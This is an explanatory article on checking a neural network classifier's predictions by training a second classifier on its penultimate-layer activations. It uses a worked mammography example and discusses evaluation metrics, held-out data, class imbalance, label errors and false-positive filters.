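# Checking a neural network's predictions with a second classifier trained on its penultimate-layer activations

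## What is being checked, and what does the check read?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and a neural network classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. Even an accurate one makes mistakes, and its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, argue that as these networks spread into driving and healthcare, safety comes to depend on detecting wrong predictions in time to intervene. One way to attempt this is to train a second, smaller classifier that uses numbers from inside the first network to estimate whether a given prediction is right. The first network is called the primary network and stays unchanged, and the smaller one is called the secondary classifier.

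The simplest setting is a binary classifier, which has two classes. For example, *Convolutional Neural Networks for the Segmentation of Microcalcification in Mammography Imaging* describes a network that detects microcalcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. The detector classifies small square patches of the image, 49 pixels on a side in the best-performing version, and it reached 98.22% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of patches from each class. It therefore misclassified about 18 patches in every thousand, and its answers alone do not show which ones.

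### From an image patch to a prediction

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function (*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which varies with the network's input, while the weights and biases stay fixed after training.

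The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests thinking of all the layers except the last as building a representation of the input, and the last layer as a linear predictor that works on this representation. The check reads the activations of the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer and produces the finished representation that the output layer turns into class scores. The number of activations depends on the network. Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, read 256 per image from a small network for handwritten digits, while Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, read 2,048 from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

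Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the mammogram network has only three penultimate units, and that one patch produces the activations 1.2, 0 and 2.0. (The middle unit's weighted sum came out negative, so ReLU set it to zero.) The output layer holds one set of weights for each class. For "calcification" let the weights be 1.5, −1.0 and 0.4, with a bias of −0.2. The score is then

1.5 × 1.2 − 1.0 × 0 + 0.4 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.4

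If the weights for "no calcification" are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.9 and the bias is 0.2, the score is 1.4. A unit's activation counts as evidence for a class when its weight is positive and against it when negative. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (2019) shows that the ResNet-50 units with the largest positive weights for the class "sand snake" respond to snake-like structures in the image.

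These raw scores, called logits, are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they need not add up to one. The softmax function deals with both problems. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* sets out, it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For logits of 2.4 and 1.4 the exponentials are 11.02 and 4.06, so the network gives "calcification" a probability of 11.02 / 15.08, or 0.73, and "no calcification" the remaining 0.27. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters:

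p(calcification) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.4 − 1.4)) = 0.73

A decision threshold usually turns a probability such as 0.73 into a prediction. The prediction is positive if the probability exceeds the threshold and negative otherwise, so this patch counts as a calcification at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of an introductory course, warns against treating 0.5 as a natural choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare. Both conditions hold in cancer screening. The threshold also matters to the check, because moving it can make a correct prediction wrong without changing any of the network's activations.

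### Four outcomes, and a missing label

A binary prediction can be a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the prediction, and "true" and "false" refer to whether it was correct. A confusion matrix is a table of these four outcomes.

| | Patch contains a calcification | Patch contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts "calcification" | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
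| Network predicts "no calcification" | False negative (FN), an overlooked finding | True negative (TN) |

Filling in this table requires the true label, which nobody has at the moment of prediction. A biopsy may supply it weeks later, but no one will ever re-examine most patches with a negative prediction. The probability of 0.73 cannot replace the label, because it is the network's own estimate and, as Google puts it, "not reality, or ground truth". So the check has to infer the outcome. Since the prediction is known, the only uncertainty is whether it was correct. A patch that the network marked as a calcification, for example, can only be a true positive or a false positive.

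The method records the penultimate-layer activations that the primary network produced for past predictions whose outcomes are known. It then trains a secondary classifier to recognise, from the activations alone, which outcome a new prediction is likely to have.

The method assumes that wrong predictions leave a recognisable pattern in the activations. Researchers had long looked for such patterns by eye. The mammography study, for instance, took the network's feature vectors for misclassified patches and plotted them using t-SNE, a technique that compresses long lists of numbers into a few dimensions. A secondary classifier replaces this inspection with a learned rule that can run on every new patch. The classifier can be very simple. Gorbett and Blanchard used a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, and gave it the softmax outputs as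 well as the penultimate activations. Joung and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network, which they call a prober.

### Where the idea belongs

The general task, called misclassification detection or failure prediction, is to tell a model's wrong predictions from its right ones without knowing the true labels. The standard baseline needs no second classifier. It uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network gives its top class (0.73 for the patch above), and treats low values as a warning. Researchers are still trying to replace this baseline with measures of the network's internal activations. For example, *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) monitors several layers at once, on the grounds that a network that has learned a misleading shortcut can be confidently wrong without any sign of it in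 the output.

A related task, out-of-distribution detection, is to find inputs unlike anything in the training data. It overlaps with failure prediction, since a network trained only on mammograms is likely to be wrong about a photograph of a cat. But the network can also misclassify an ordinary mammogram patch, and an out-of-distribution detector isn't designed to catch that error. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution detection methods consistently do worse than the maximum softmax probability when used for failure prediction. Results from one task are therefore poor evidence about the other.

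Most published versions of the check sort predictions only into right and wrong. The prober of Joung and colleagues outputs "hit" or "miss". The "observer" in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models* (2018) learns to predict the success or failure of an existing classifier from features collected inside it. DeChant and colleagues, in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a "meta" network on the outputs of either the final or an intermediate layer. In 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and the network, it correctly predicted whether the underlying network was right. Gorbett and Blanchard's support vector machine also has two categories, but its category for faulty predictions includes corrupted images, images from unknown classes and adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) as well as ordinary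 misclassifications.

No standard paper covers the four-group form, and the closest work checks only positive predictions. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), a network searched video frames for objects, and people marked which detections were false alarms. The researchers then took 4,096 numbers per detection from the second-to-last fully connected layer and used them to build single-neuron correctors that filter out such false positives. *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection* (2022) uses a second classifier to label each lesion found by a network as a true or false positive, and deletes the false ones. That classifier relies on estimates of the network's uncertainty, so its output resembles the check's more than its input does. Neither system looks for false negatives, which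 are often the most important mistakes in cancer screening.

The word "positive" means different things in different papers, and sometimes within one paper. For the mammogram network, a positive is a patch with a calcification, but for a misclassification detector it may be any wrong prediction, whether a false alarm or a miss. Joung and colleagues treat correct predictions as the positive class when they set up their data, but treat wrong predictions as positive for one of their measures.

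### How to measure a check

For example, the primary network might make 40 mistakes on a batch of 1,000 patches. The secondary classifier gives each prediction an error score, which is higher when the prediction looks more likely to be wrong.

The most common summary of such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. *ViLU* (2025) and many other failure-prediction papers report it. With an AUROC of 0.90, the mistake has the higher score in about 90 of 100 random pairs, each containing one of the 40 mistakes and one of the 960 correct predictions. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

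A user needs a cut-off above which the check raises a flag, and wants to know how often a flag is justified. Flag precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. If the check flags 100 of the 1,000 patches and 30 of those are mistakes, flag precision is 30%. Flag precision depends heavily on how often the primary network errs, whereas the AUROC does not. The check in the example catches three quarters of the mistakes and wrongly flags about 7% of the correct predictions. If those two rates stayed the same on a much worse network that makes 400 mistakes per thousand predictions, the check would raise about 344 flags, of which 300 would be justified. Flag precision would rise to 87% although the check would be no better than before. Gorbett and Blanchard tested their detector on equal numbers of correct and faulty inputs, so any precision measured in that test would be lower in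 a setting where faults are rare.

The two measures can differ widely in practice. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the prober of Joung and colleagues reached an AUROC of 98.37%, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly flag precision averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 39.98%. The primary network was right about 51 times for every mistake, so guessing would have scored around 2% on the second measure. The prober had clearly learned something, but a user acting on its flags should still expect many false alarms. Plain accuracy is misleading here. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the network was right 13 times for every mistake, so a check that approved every prediction would have been correct 92.9% of the time, slightly more often than the prober, which was correct 92.3% of the time.

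Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the mammogram network is well calibrated, then of 100 patches that it scores at 0.73, about 73 contain a calcification; if only 60 do, it is overconfident. Calibration can't be judged from a single case. *Classifier Calibration*, a tutorial, compares this to judging a weather forecaster, which takes about a year of forecasts. A network can also become overconfident without changing any of its answers. Doubling all the weights and biases in the output layer of the worked example changes the logits to 4.8 and 2.8. The prediction is still "calcification", but its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that when a model already classifies every training example correctly, the usual training objective keeps improving as the logits are inflated in this way, without limit. The secondary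 classifier's calibration also needs checking if its error scores will be read as probabilities. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Abstention means withholding a prediction, usually to pass the case to a person. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models* gives the examples of a doctor who takes over when confidence in a diagnosis is low, and a self-driving car that slows down or falls back on other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence. If the mammogram system sends the 100 flagged patches to a radiologist, the network classifies the other 900 with 10 mistakes, so its error rate falls from 4% on all the patches to 1.1% on the ones it keeps. The radiologist has to read 100 extra patches, 70 of which the network had classified correctly.

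## How is the check built and run?

Building the check requires a trained primary network and several thousand labelled cases that the network has never seen. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the primary network. Its weights and biases no longer change, and dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, stays off, so that the same input always produces the same activations.
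2. Run the network on labelled cases that played no part in its training.
3. For each case, store the penultimate activations (written h), the prediction and the true label.
4. Compare the prediction with the label and assign the case to one of the four outcome groups.
5. Train the secondary classifier to predict the outcome group from h.
6. On further labelled cases that neither model has seen, choose the error score above which the check will raise a flag.
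7. For each new input, run the primary network, pass h to the secondary classifier, and flag the prediction if its error score exceeds the threshold.

Apart from the four groups, this method is close to Gorbett and Blanchard's. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) freeze an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image. They then train a second model to estimate the probabilities of six outcomes for each box, rather than only whether the detector is right or wrong. An object that the detector overlooks has no box, so the second model can't be used to examine false negatives. A patch classifier avoids this problem because it makes a prediction for every patch.

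In the four-group form, the secondary classifier outputs four probabilities, but only two of the groups are possible given the primary network's prediction. Suppose the primary network predicts "calcification" and the secondary classifier gives 0.48 for TP, 0.32 for FP, 0.15 for TN and 0.05 for FN. Only TP and FP are possible for a positive prediction, so the error score is 0.32 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.40. Training separate secondary classifiers on the positive and negative predictions gives the same kind of score directly.

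### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network for detecting calcifications runs on 10,000 held-out patches, of which 1,000 contain a calcification. It correctly flags 850 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 450 others. If 60% of the patches are used to train the secondary classifier, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for a final test, the groups divide as follows.

| Outcome group | All cases | Training | Threshold | Test |
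|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 850 | 510 | 170 | 170 |
| FP | 450 | 270 | 90 | 90 |
| TN | 8,550 | 5,130 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| FN | 150 | 90 | 30 | 30 |

For the three-unit network of the earlier arithmetic, with a decision threshold of 0.5, four rows of the stored data might look like this.

| h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | p(calcification) | Prediction | True label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | calcification | calcification | TP |
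| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.71 | calcification | none | FP |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15 | none | none | TN |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.40 | none | calcification | FN |

The secondary classifier takes the activations as input and learns to predict the last column. The true label is needed only to work out the group and must not be an input, because it won't be available when the check is used. The first two patches have almost the same probability, but their third activations differ considerably. If the same difference recurs across the 270 false positives in the training portion, the secondary classifier can learn it.

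The 10,000 patches yield only 150 false negatives, of which 90 remain for training. A test on 30 of the 150 is also imprecise. If the check catches 24 of those 30, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%.

The number of columns makes the shortage worse. With the 2,048 activations of ResNet-50, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,300 rows perfectly, even if their groups are random. A perfect score on the training rows is therefore no evidence that the check works. Gorbett and Blanchard faced this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where their network misclassified only 475 test images. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until it has tested on every part. Every row is used for both training and testing, but never in the same round.

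Patches from one patient resemble each other, so they should all go in the same data split. *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection* reports a test on held-out patients. The researchers also trained each false-positive classifier five times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

### Why the cases must be new to the primary network

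The primary network's training set is usually the largest collection of labelled cases available, but the network's mistakes on it are a poor guide to its mistakes on new cases. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that second models which learn from training-set mistakes may fail when training accuracy is high, because training has left few or no mistakes to learn from.

Training also changes the activations. If a training patch has a scratch that looks like a calcium deposit, the network has probably learned to classify it correctly, and its activations would enter the secondary classifier's table as a true negative. The network hasn't been trained on a new patch with a similar scratch, so it may produce a false positive. The secondary classifier would then have learned to approve a pattern that it should flag. The penultimate layer is especially prone to this problem because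 later layers are more likely to overfit, and because training tends to pull each class's activations into a tight cluster (called neural collapse in its extreme form).

Setting data aside for the secondary classifier can make the primary network less accurate, because it has fewer examples to learn from. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the primary network, 10,000 for the secondary classifier and 10,000 for tuning, and kept the 10,000 test images for the final evaluation. The primary network reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.5% in the standard setup.

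A direct comparison by Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, seems to contradict the held-out rule. They trained a small confidence network on either the primary network's training data or a validation set of 10% of the samples. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, with wrong predictions as the positive class.

| Data and primary network | Training data | Validation set |
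|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 59.72% | 38.22% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 45.45% | 31.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers), small convolutional network | 48.64% | 43.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 53.72% | 53.01% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.55% | 73.82% |

The validation set did worse in four of the five comparisons, and much worse on MNIST. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the small number of mistakes in the validation set. For MNIST, it holds 6,000 images, a tenth of the training images, and a network with more than 97% accuracy makes fewer than 180 mistakes on them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.56% on the training data but only 65.96% on the validation set, so the validation set had a much higher rate of mistakes, and it gave a slightly better result. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier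 version of the experiment, which also tested a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Each pixel counts as a case, so mistakes are plentiful, and the two sources of data gave almost equal results (50.28% and 50.15%).

These results show that a tiny held-out set can be worse than a large training set, but not that training-set mistakes resemble new ones. The confidence network also had an advantage over a plain outcome classifier because it learned a graded target that carries some information even when the prediction is correct.

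Labelling new cases after the primary network is finished avoids the trade-off, because the network keeps all its training data. Routine follow-up supplies labels mostly for positive predictions, so someone also has to label a random sample of the negative ones. In the invented example, that means examining 58 negative predictions for every false negative found.

### Choosing and training the secondary classifier

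A simple model is a sensible starting point because the rare groups have so few rows. Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A linear support vector machine also uses a weighted sum, but its weights are set to leave the widest margin between the groups. Gorbett and Blanchard found that linear support vector machines generalised better on their high-dimensional data than versions with curved boundaries.

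More flexible models can help a little. Chen and colleagues compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Their inputs were the outputs of simple classifiers attached to every layer of the primary network. Boosting reached an AUROC of 0.91 and logistic regression 0.88, a gap they could not explain. Two-layer neural networks did about as well as boosting. Corbière and colleagues found that making their small network deeper did not improve results. Results did improve when they gave the secondary model its own copy of the primary network's earlier layers and trained that copy further, which raised the CIFAR-100 result from 71.30% to 73.55%. The primary network stays frozen in this variant, but the total computation doubles, and the check no longer uses the activations that produced the prediction.

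A linear model is limited when it sorts predictions only into right and wrong, because mistakes are most common where the two logits are close, midway between a confident "calcification" and a confident "none". A weighted sum of the activations can rise or fall between these extremes, but it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. The highest softmax probability does separate the middle from the ends, since it is near 0.5 in the middle and near 1 at both ends. This is one reason to append the softmax outputs to h, as Gorbett and Blanchard did. The outputs are fully determined by h and the output layer's weights, but they put that information in a form a linear model can use. Gorbett and Blanchard also sorted them, so that the first added column always holds the top class's probability. A binary network needs only one added column, because the second probability is one minus the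 first. Comparing TP with FP, and FN with TN, also avoids the problem, since each comparison covers only one side of the middle.

The columns should have similar scales. If one activation ranges from 0 to 20 and a softmax probability from 0 to 1, the probability needs a much larger weight to have the same influence, and most linear models penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. The usual remedy is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the secondary classifier's training rows, and the check must use the same numbers for every later case. A unit that outputs zero for all the training rows has a standard deviation of zero, so its column must be removed.

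The groups also differ greatly in size. A classifier that labeled every negative prediction in the example a true negative would be right 98.3% of the time but find no false negatives. Gorbett and Blanchard discarded rows from the larger groups to balance them, but reducing all four groups in the example to 150 rows would leave only 600 of the 10,000. Reweighting keeps all the rows and makes each mistake on a rare group count for more in training. With weights inversely proportional to group size, one false negative counts as much as 57 true negatives.

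Both remedies distort the probabilities. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of false and true negatives gives a negative prediction an 80% probability of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. The original data has 57 true negatives for each false negative, so the actual odds are 4 to 57, a probability of about 6.6%. Negative predictions keep the same order by score, but the threshold in step 6 should come from data in which the groups have their natural proportions.

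Changing the secondary model's training target can also help it learn more from scarce mistakes. Corbière and colleagues trained theirs to estimate the true class probability, the probability that the primary network gives to the correct class. For a patch with p(calcification) = 0.73, this is 0.73 if a calcification is present and 0.27 if not. In a binary classifier with a decision threshold of 0.5, the prediction is right if this value is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below. The target also distinguishes a narrowly wrong prediction at 0.45 from a confident mistake at 0.05. On CIFAR-10, it scored 49.94% on the precision-recall measure, against 47.95% for plain right/wrong labels. On SVHN the difference was smaller, 50.72% against 50.00%.

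If there are too few mistakes even for this, the check can learn mainly from correct predictions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* sets out such a method. It takes the penultimate activations of correctly classified training cases, removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, and stores what remains separately for each class. It then measures how far a new case lies from its 100th nearest neighbour in the predicted class. The method converts this distance, and the maximum softmax probability, into percentiles among correctly classified validation cases, so that the two are on the same scale. The final score is

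S = w ln(s₁) + (1 − w) ln(s₂)

where s₁ is the percentile score for the softmax probability, s₂ is the one for the distance, and low values of S signal a likely mistake. Only the weight w requires examples of mistakes. The researchers choose it on one half of the validation set, test it on the other, and average over five random splits. Fitting one number takes far fewer mistakes than fitting 2,048.

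### Setting the threshold and running the check

The threshold depends on how much work each flag creates. If radiologists can re-read 2% of all patches, the threshold can be the score that 2% of the patches in the threshold portion exceed. Positive and negative predictions can have separate thresholds, which makes sense when missing a calcification is worse than raising a false alarm.

Reading the scores as probabilities requires a further calibration step. When Nakaya and colleagues added internal features to their error estimator, it identified errors better in 15 of 16 test conditions, but the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities, improved in only 4. They had set aside 1,500 labelled images for this estimator, using 375 to evaluate it and the rest to fit and tune it.

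The check adds little computation because the primary network already computes h. For ResNet-50, a linear secondary classifier adds about 2,000 multiplications per prediction. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that a more elaborate pipeline of two boosted-tree classifiers added between 1.60% and 1.84% to the running time on three image tasks. Maintaining the check takes more effort than running it. Moving the primary network's decision threshold changes the outcome groups, so steps 4 to 6 need repeating. Retraining the network changes the activations, so the work starts again from step 1.

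### Wrong labels in the outcome groups

Step 4 treats the recorded label as the truth. If a radiologist overlooked a calcification that the network found, the patch is recorded as a false positive even though the network was right. If radiologists overlooked 5% of the calcifications in the invented example, about 43 of the 850 true positives would be recorded as false positives and make up roughly 9% of that group.

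False negatives are more vulnerable to label errors because there are so few of them and so many true negatives. If 1% of all labels were wrong at random, about 86 true negatives would be labeled "calcification" and counted as false negatives. The group would grow from 150 to 234, and more than a third of it would be correct predictions. A secondary classifier trained on these rows would learn to flag some ordinary true negatives, and a test with the same kind of labels would count those flags as correct. A 1% error rate is optimistic for medical images. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 3% to 5% for radiologists' day-to-day errors.

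Some secondary classifiers tolerate random label errors fairly well. Chen and colleagues gave 30% of the images a random wrong label when training both the primary and secondary models, then tested on clean labels. The AUROC of their boosted trees fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. But their primary network misclassified more than a fifth of its test images, so there were many genuine mistakes. Real labelling errors also tend to fall on difficult cases, where the network is more likely to be wrong.

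The method of Chaudhry and colleagues looks for wrong labels using values from the same layer that the check reads. It takes the final hidden layer's values just before the nonlinear function and reduces them to a few dimensions, including the line that joins the averages of the two classes. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, using a technique that limits the influence of outliers. For each case it computes

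Λ = likelihood under the other label / likelihood under the given label

and reports a probable labelling error if Λ, averaged over ten random choices of dimensions, exceeds 2.

The tests used a pre-trained DenseNet-121 network and simulated labeling errors by flipping 5% of the labels at random. In a set of chest X-rays, the method found 84.7% of the wrong labels, and 84.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Confident learning, an established method that uses the network's predictions, found 42.3% of the wrong labels, but 94.2% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On a breast ultrasound set with only 546 training images, the new method found 7.4% of the wrong labels. The method handles only two classes at a time, and the labels it examined were ones the network had trained on.

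On the check's held-out cases, the method can also report confident false positives whose labels are correct, because it reports cases whose activations look like those of the opposite class. Deleting every reported case would therefore remove many of the genuine mistakes that the secondary classifier needs. It is safer to have an expert recheck the reported cases and correct any wrong labels.

The expert can also re-read every apparent mistake. In the example with 1% random label errors, the roughly 688 apparent mistakes would include 94 of the 100 wrong labels. Labels in the threshold and test portions need the most care, since errors there distort the measured performance as well as the check itself. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples (2025)* reports that classifiers used to find labelling errors benefit more from a clean calibration set than from a noisy one, and that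 a few dozen examples can be enough to calibrate them. Estimating how often the check catches false negatives takes many more examples, as the 30 test cases in the example show.

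## What does sorting into four groups add to sorting into right and wrong?

The primary network's prediction rules out two of the four outcome groups, so the secondary classifier only has to choose between the other two, which amounts to deciding whether the prediction is right. At run time, the four groups therefore give no more information than the labels "right" and "wrong", but they change how the secondary classifier learns and how its results should be measured.

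### Two detectors inside one classifier

A linear four-way classifier computes a score for each group using that group's own weights, for example z_FP = w_FP · h + b_FP. The dot means multiplying each activation in h by its weight and adding the results. Softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities. This calculation doesn't use the primary network's prediction, so it can choose a group that contradicts it. For a patch that the primary network marked as a calcification, the output might be 0.20 for TP, 0.25 for FP, 0.50 for TN and 0.05 for FN. The most probable group is then "true negative", which is impossible for a positive prediction.

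The remedy is the rescaling already used for the error score, which keeps only the two possible groups. With softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

ln(p_FP / p_TP) = (w_FP − w_TP) · h + (b_FP − b_TP)

This is an ordinary logistic regression that separates false positives from true positives. The same subtraction for FN and TN gives one that separates false negatives from true negatives. With the constraint, the four-way classifier is therefore two error detectors, and the network's prediction determines which one to use.

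Training them as a single four-way classifier wastes effort. The usual training loss for a false positive is −ln p_FP, which splits into two parts:

−ln p_FP = −ln(p_TP + p_FP) − ln[p_FP / (p_TP + p_FP)]

The part containing only the sum p_TP + p_FP shrinks as the classifier gets better at recognizing that the prediction was positive, which the user already knows. Only the part with the fraction concerns whether the prediction was wrong, and training the two detectors separately leaves just that part.

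The same redundancy can make a weak check look strong. In the invented example of 10,000 patches, a researcher might report how well the classifier separates the 450 false positives from the other 9,550 cases. Of these, 850 are true positives and 8,700 are negative predictions, which are easy to tell from false positives because the output layer already puts them on the other side of the decision threshold. If the classifier separates the false positives perfectly from the negative predictions, but with an AUROC of only 0.70 from the true positives, the reported AUROC is (8,700 × 1 + 850 × 0.70) / 9,550, or about 0.97.

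A single AUROC for right against wrong has a similar flaw. In the example, 35% of the positive predictions are wrong, compared with 1.7% of the negative ones. A check could give every positive prediction the same high error score and every negative prediction the same low one. It would reach an AUROC of 0.83 (counting ties as half) without distinguishing between predictions within either class. Computing the AUROC separately for each predicted class would reveal this, because both values would be 0.5.

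### What the split gains and what it costs

If a unit responds to bright specks that suggest a calcification, a high activation makes a positive prediction more likely to be right and a negative prediction more likely to be wrong. A linear right/wrong detector has only one weight for that unit, so the weight has to be a compromise between the two cases. Two separate detectors, one for positive predictions and one for negative, can give the unit weights of opposite sign. The right/wrong detector can match them if its inputs also include the prediction and the product of the prediction with each activation, but it then has as many weights as the two detectors together. Boosted trees and other flexible models can learn the reversal without these extra inputs if they have enough examples.

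Looking at each predicted class separately also shows how likely a flagged prediction is to be wrong. Suppose the check runs on 10,000 new patches with the same mix of outcomes, catches 80% of the mistakes of each kind, and flags 10% of the correct predictions.

| | Positive predictions | Negative predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 450 | 150 |
| Wrong predictions flagged | 360 | 120 |
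| Correct predictions | 850 | 8,550 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 85 | 855 |
| All flags | 445 | 975 |
| Flag precision | 81% | 12% |

Both detectors are equally good by these two rates, yet a flag on a positive prediction is usually justified and a flag on a negative one usually isn't. The combined precision of 34% describes neither. The difference comes entirely from how often each kind of prediction is wrong:

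odds that a flag is justified = odds that the prediction is wrong × (catch rate / false-flag rate)

The last factor is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 in both columns. The odds that a prediction is wrong are 450 to 850 for positive predictions, but only 150 to 8,550 for negative ones. For half of its flags on negative predictions to be correct, a detector that catches 80% of false negatives could flag only 120 of the 8,550 true negatives, or 1.4%.

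A radiologist would have to re-read about eight flagged negative predictions to find one overlooked calcification, which may be well worth the time. The threshold for each class can reflect how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose re-reading a patch always corrects a mistake, an uncorrected false alarm is 4 times as bad as having to re-read a patch, and an overlooked calcification is 50 times as bad. Re-reading is then worthwhile when the probability of a mistake exceeds 1/4, or 25%, for positive predictions and 1/50, or 2%, for negative ones. A 25% threshold for both would leave most overlooked calcifications unflagged, because the estimated probability of a mistake is rarely that high for negative predictions, while a 2% threshold for both would send nearly every positive prediction to the radiologist.

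These thresholds can be used without four groups, as long as the error scores are calibrated, because the user of a right/wrong detector also knows the prediction and can apply a different threshold to each predicted class. The advantage of the split is that each detector learns a separate pattern of mistakes.

The drawback is that each detector has a smaller training set. In the example, a right/wrong detector learns from all 360 mistakes in the training portion, while the split leaves 270 for one detector and 90 for the other. If false positives and false negatives share a cause, such as a blurred image, the right/wrong detector can learn to recognize it from both. The shortage grows with the number of classes. With one detector for each of CIFAR-10's ten predicted classes, the 475 mistakes in Gorbett and Blanchard's study would leave fewer than 50 per detector on average.

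Whether activations help may also depend on the kind of mistake. Nakaya and colleagues broke down the results of their six-outcome error estimator for an object detector. Adding internal features improved the detection of boxes drawn around background, duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes in all 16 test conditions. For boxes in the right place with the wrong class, it helped in only 2 of the 16. A single right/wrong score would have hidden this difference. Wrong-class errors are the most similar to an ordinary classifier's mistakes, so activations may help less with ordinary classifiers, although the evidence comes from one small detector on two datasets.

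### Filters for false positives

Researchers have built the half of the four-group check that handles positive predictions. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), single-neuron correctors filter a network's pedestrian detections. The network was VGG-11, an image classifier that the researchers trained on 114,000 images of pedestrians and 375,000 images without them. The filters take as input the activations of the second-to-last fully connected layer, which is the network's last hidden layer. A detection is deleted if the filter's weighted sum of these activations is positive.

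The researchers tested filters trained as linear support vector machines on two public videos.

| Video | True positives, before and after | False positives, before and after | Share of deleted detections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 490 → 489 | 31 → 0 | 97% |
| ETH Linthescher | 4,288 → 4,170 | 9 → 0 | 7% |

The last column follows from the counts. Both filters deleted every false alarm, but the filter for the ETH video deleted 118 correct detections along with 9 wrong ones. Each correct detection it deleted became a false negative, so the filter added far more mistakes than it removed. A filter that deletes detections needs much higher precision than a check that refers them to a person.

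Even the INRIA result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained a new filter for each test video. The numbers mainly show that a neuron can separate known mistakes from correct detections, which is easy in high dimensions even if the mistakes have nothing in common. The paper proves that for points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, a flat boundary can separate a random point from a billion others with probability about 0.996.

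A third video, filmed in Nottingham, gives better evidence of a shared pattern. It had 2,896 true positives and 189 false positives. The researchers built filters from some of the false positives using Fisher's linear discriminant, a formula based on the averages and spreads of the two groups. These filters removed considerably more false positives than were used to build them. As the number used to build them grew, the filters also removed more true positives.

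Uncertainty-based filters for liver lesions also check only positive predictions. *Using uncertainty estimation to reduce false positives in liver lesion detection* (2021) used a support vector machine as the filter. The network found 75 true lesions in the test set and, in its best configuration, raised 29 false alarms on average. The filter for that configuration misclassified about 1.6% of the true lesions, or roughly one of the 75. Discarding even one true lesion could matter more than removing several false alarms.

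### Why missed objects are harder to check

If an object detector proposes no box where a pedestrian is standing, the second classifier has nothing to judge. Unlike a patch classifier, the detector also has no set of activations belonging to that pedestrian, so the check first has to find places where an object might be.

Lowering the detector's threshold is one way to get candidates. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems*, used this method to correct both kinds of error in a pedestrian detector. Their detector was a linear classifier rather than a neural network, and its inputs were 2,016 hand-designed measurements of the edges in an image patch. A much larger network, ResNet-18, supplied the labels. It took 0.01 seconds per patch, so labelling all 400,000 patches from a single video frame would have taken more than an hour.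 The researchers therefore lowered the small detector's threshold from 0 to −0.3 and looked for missed pedestrians only among the patches that passed.

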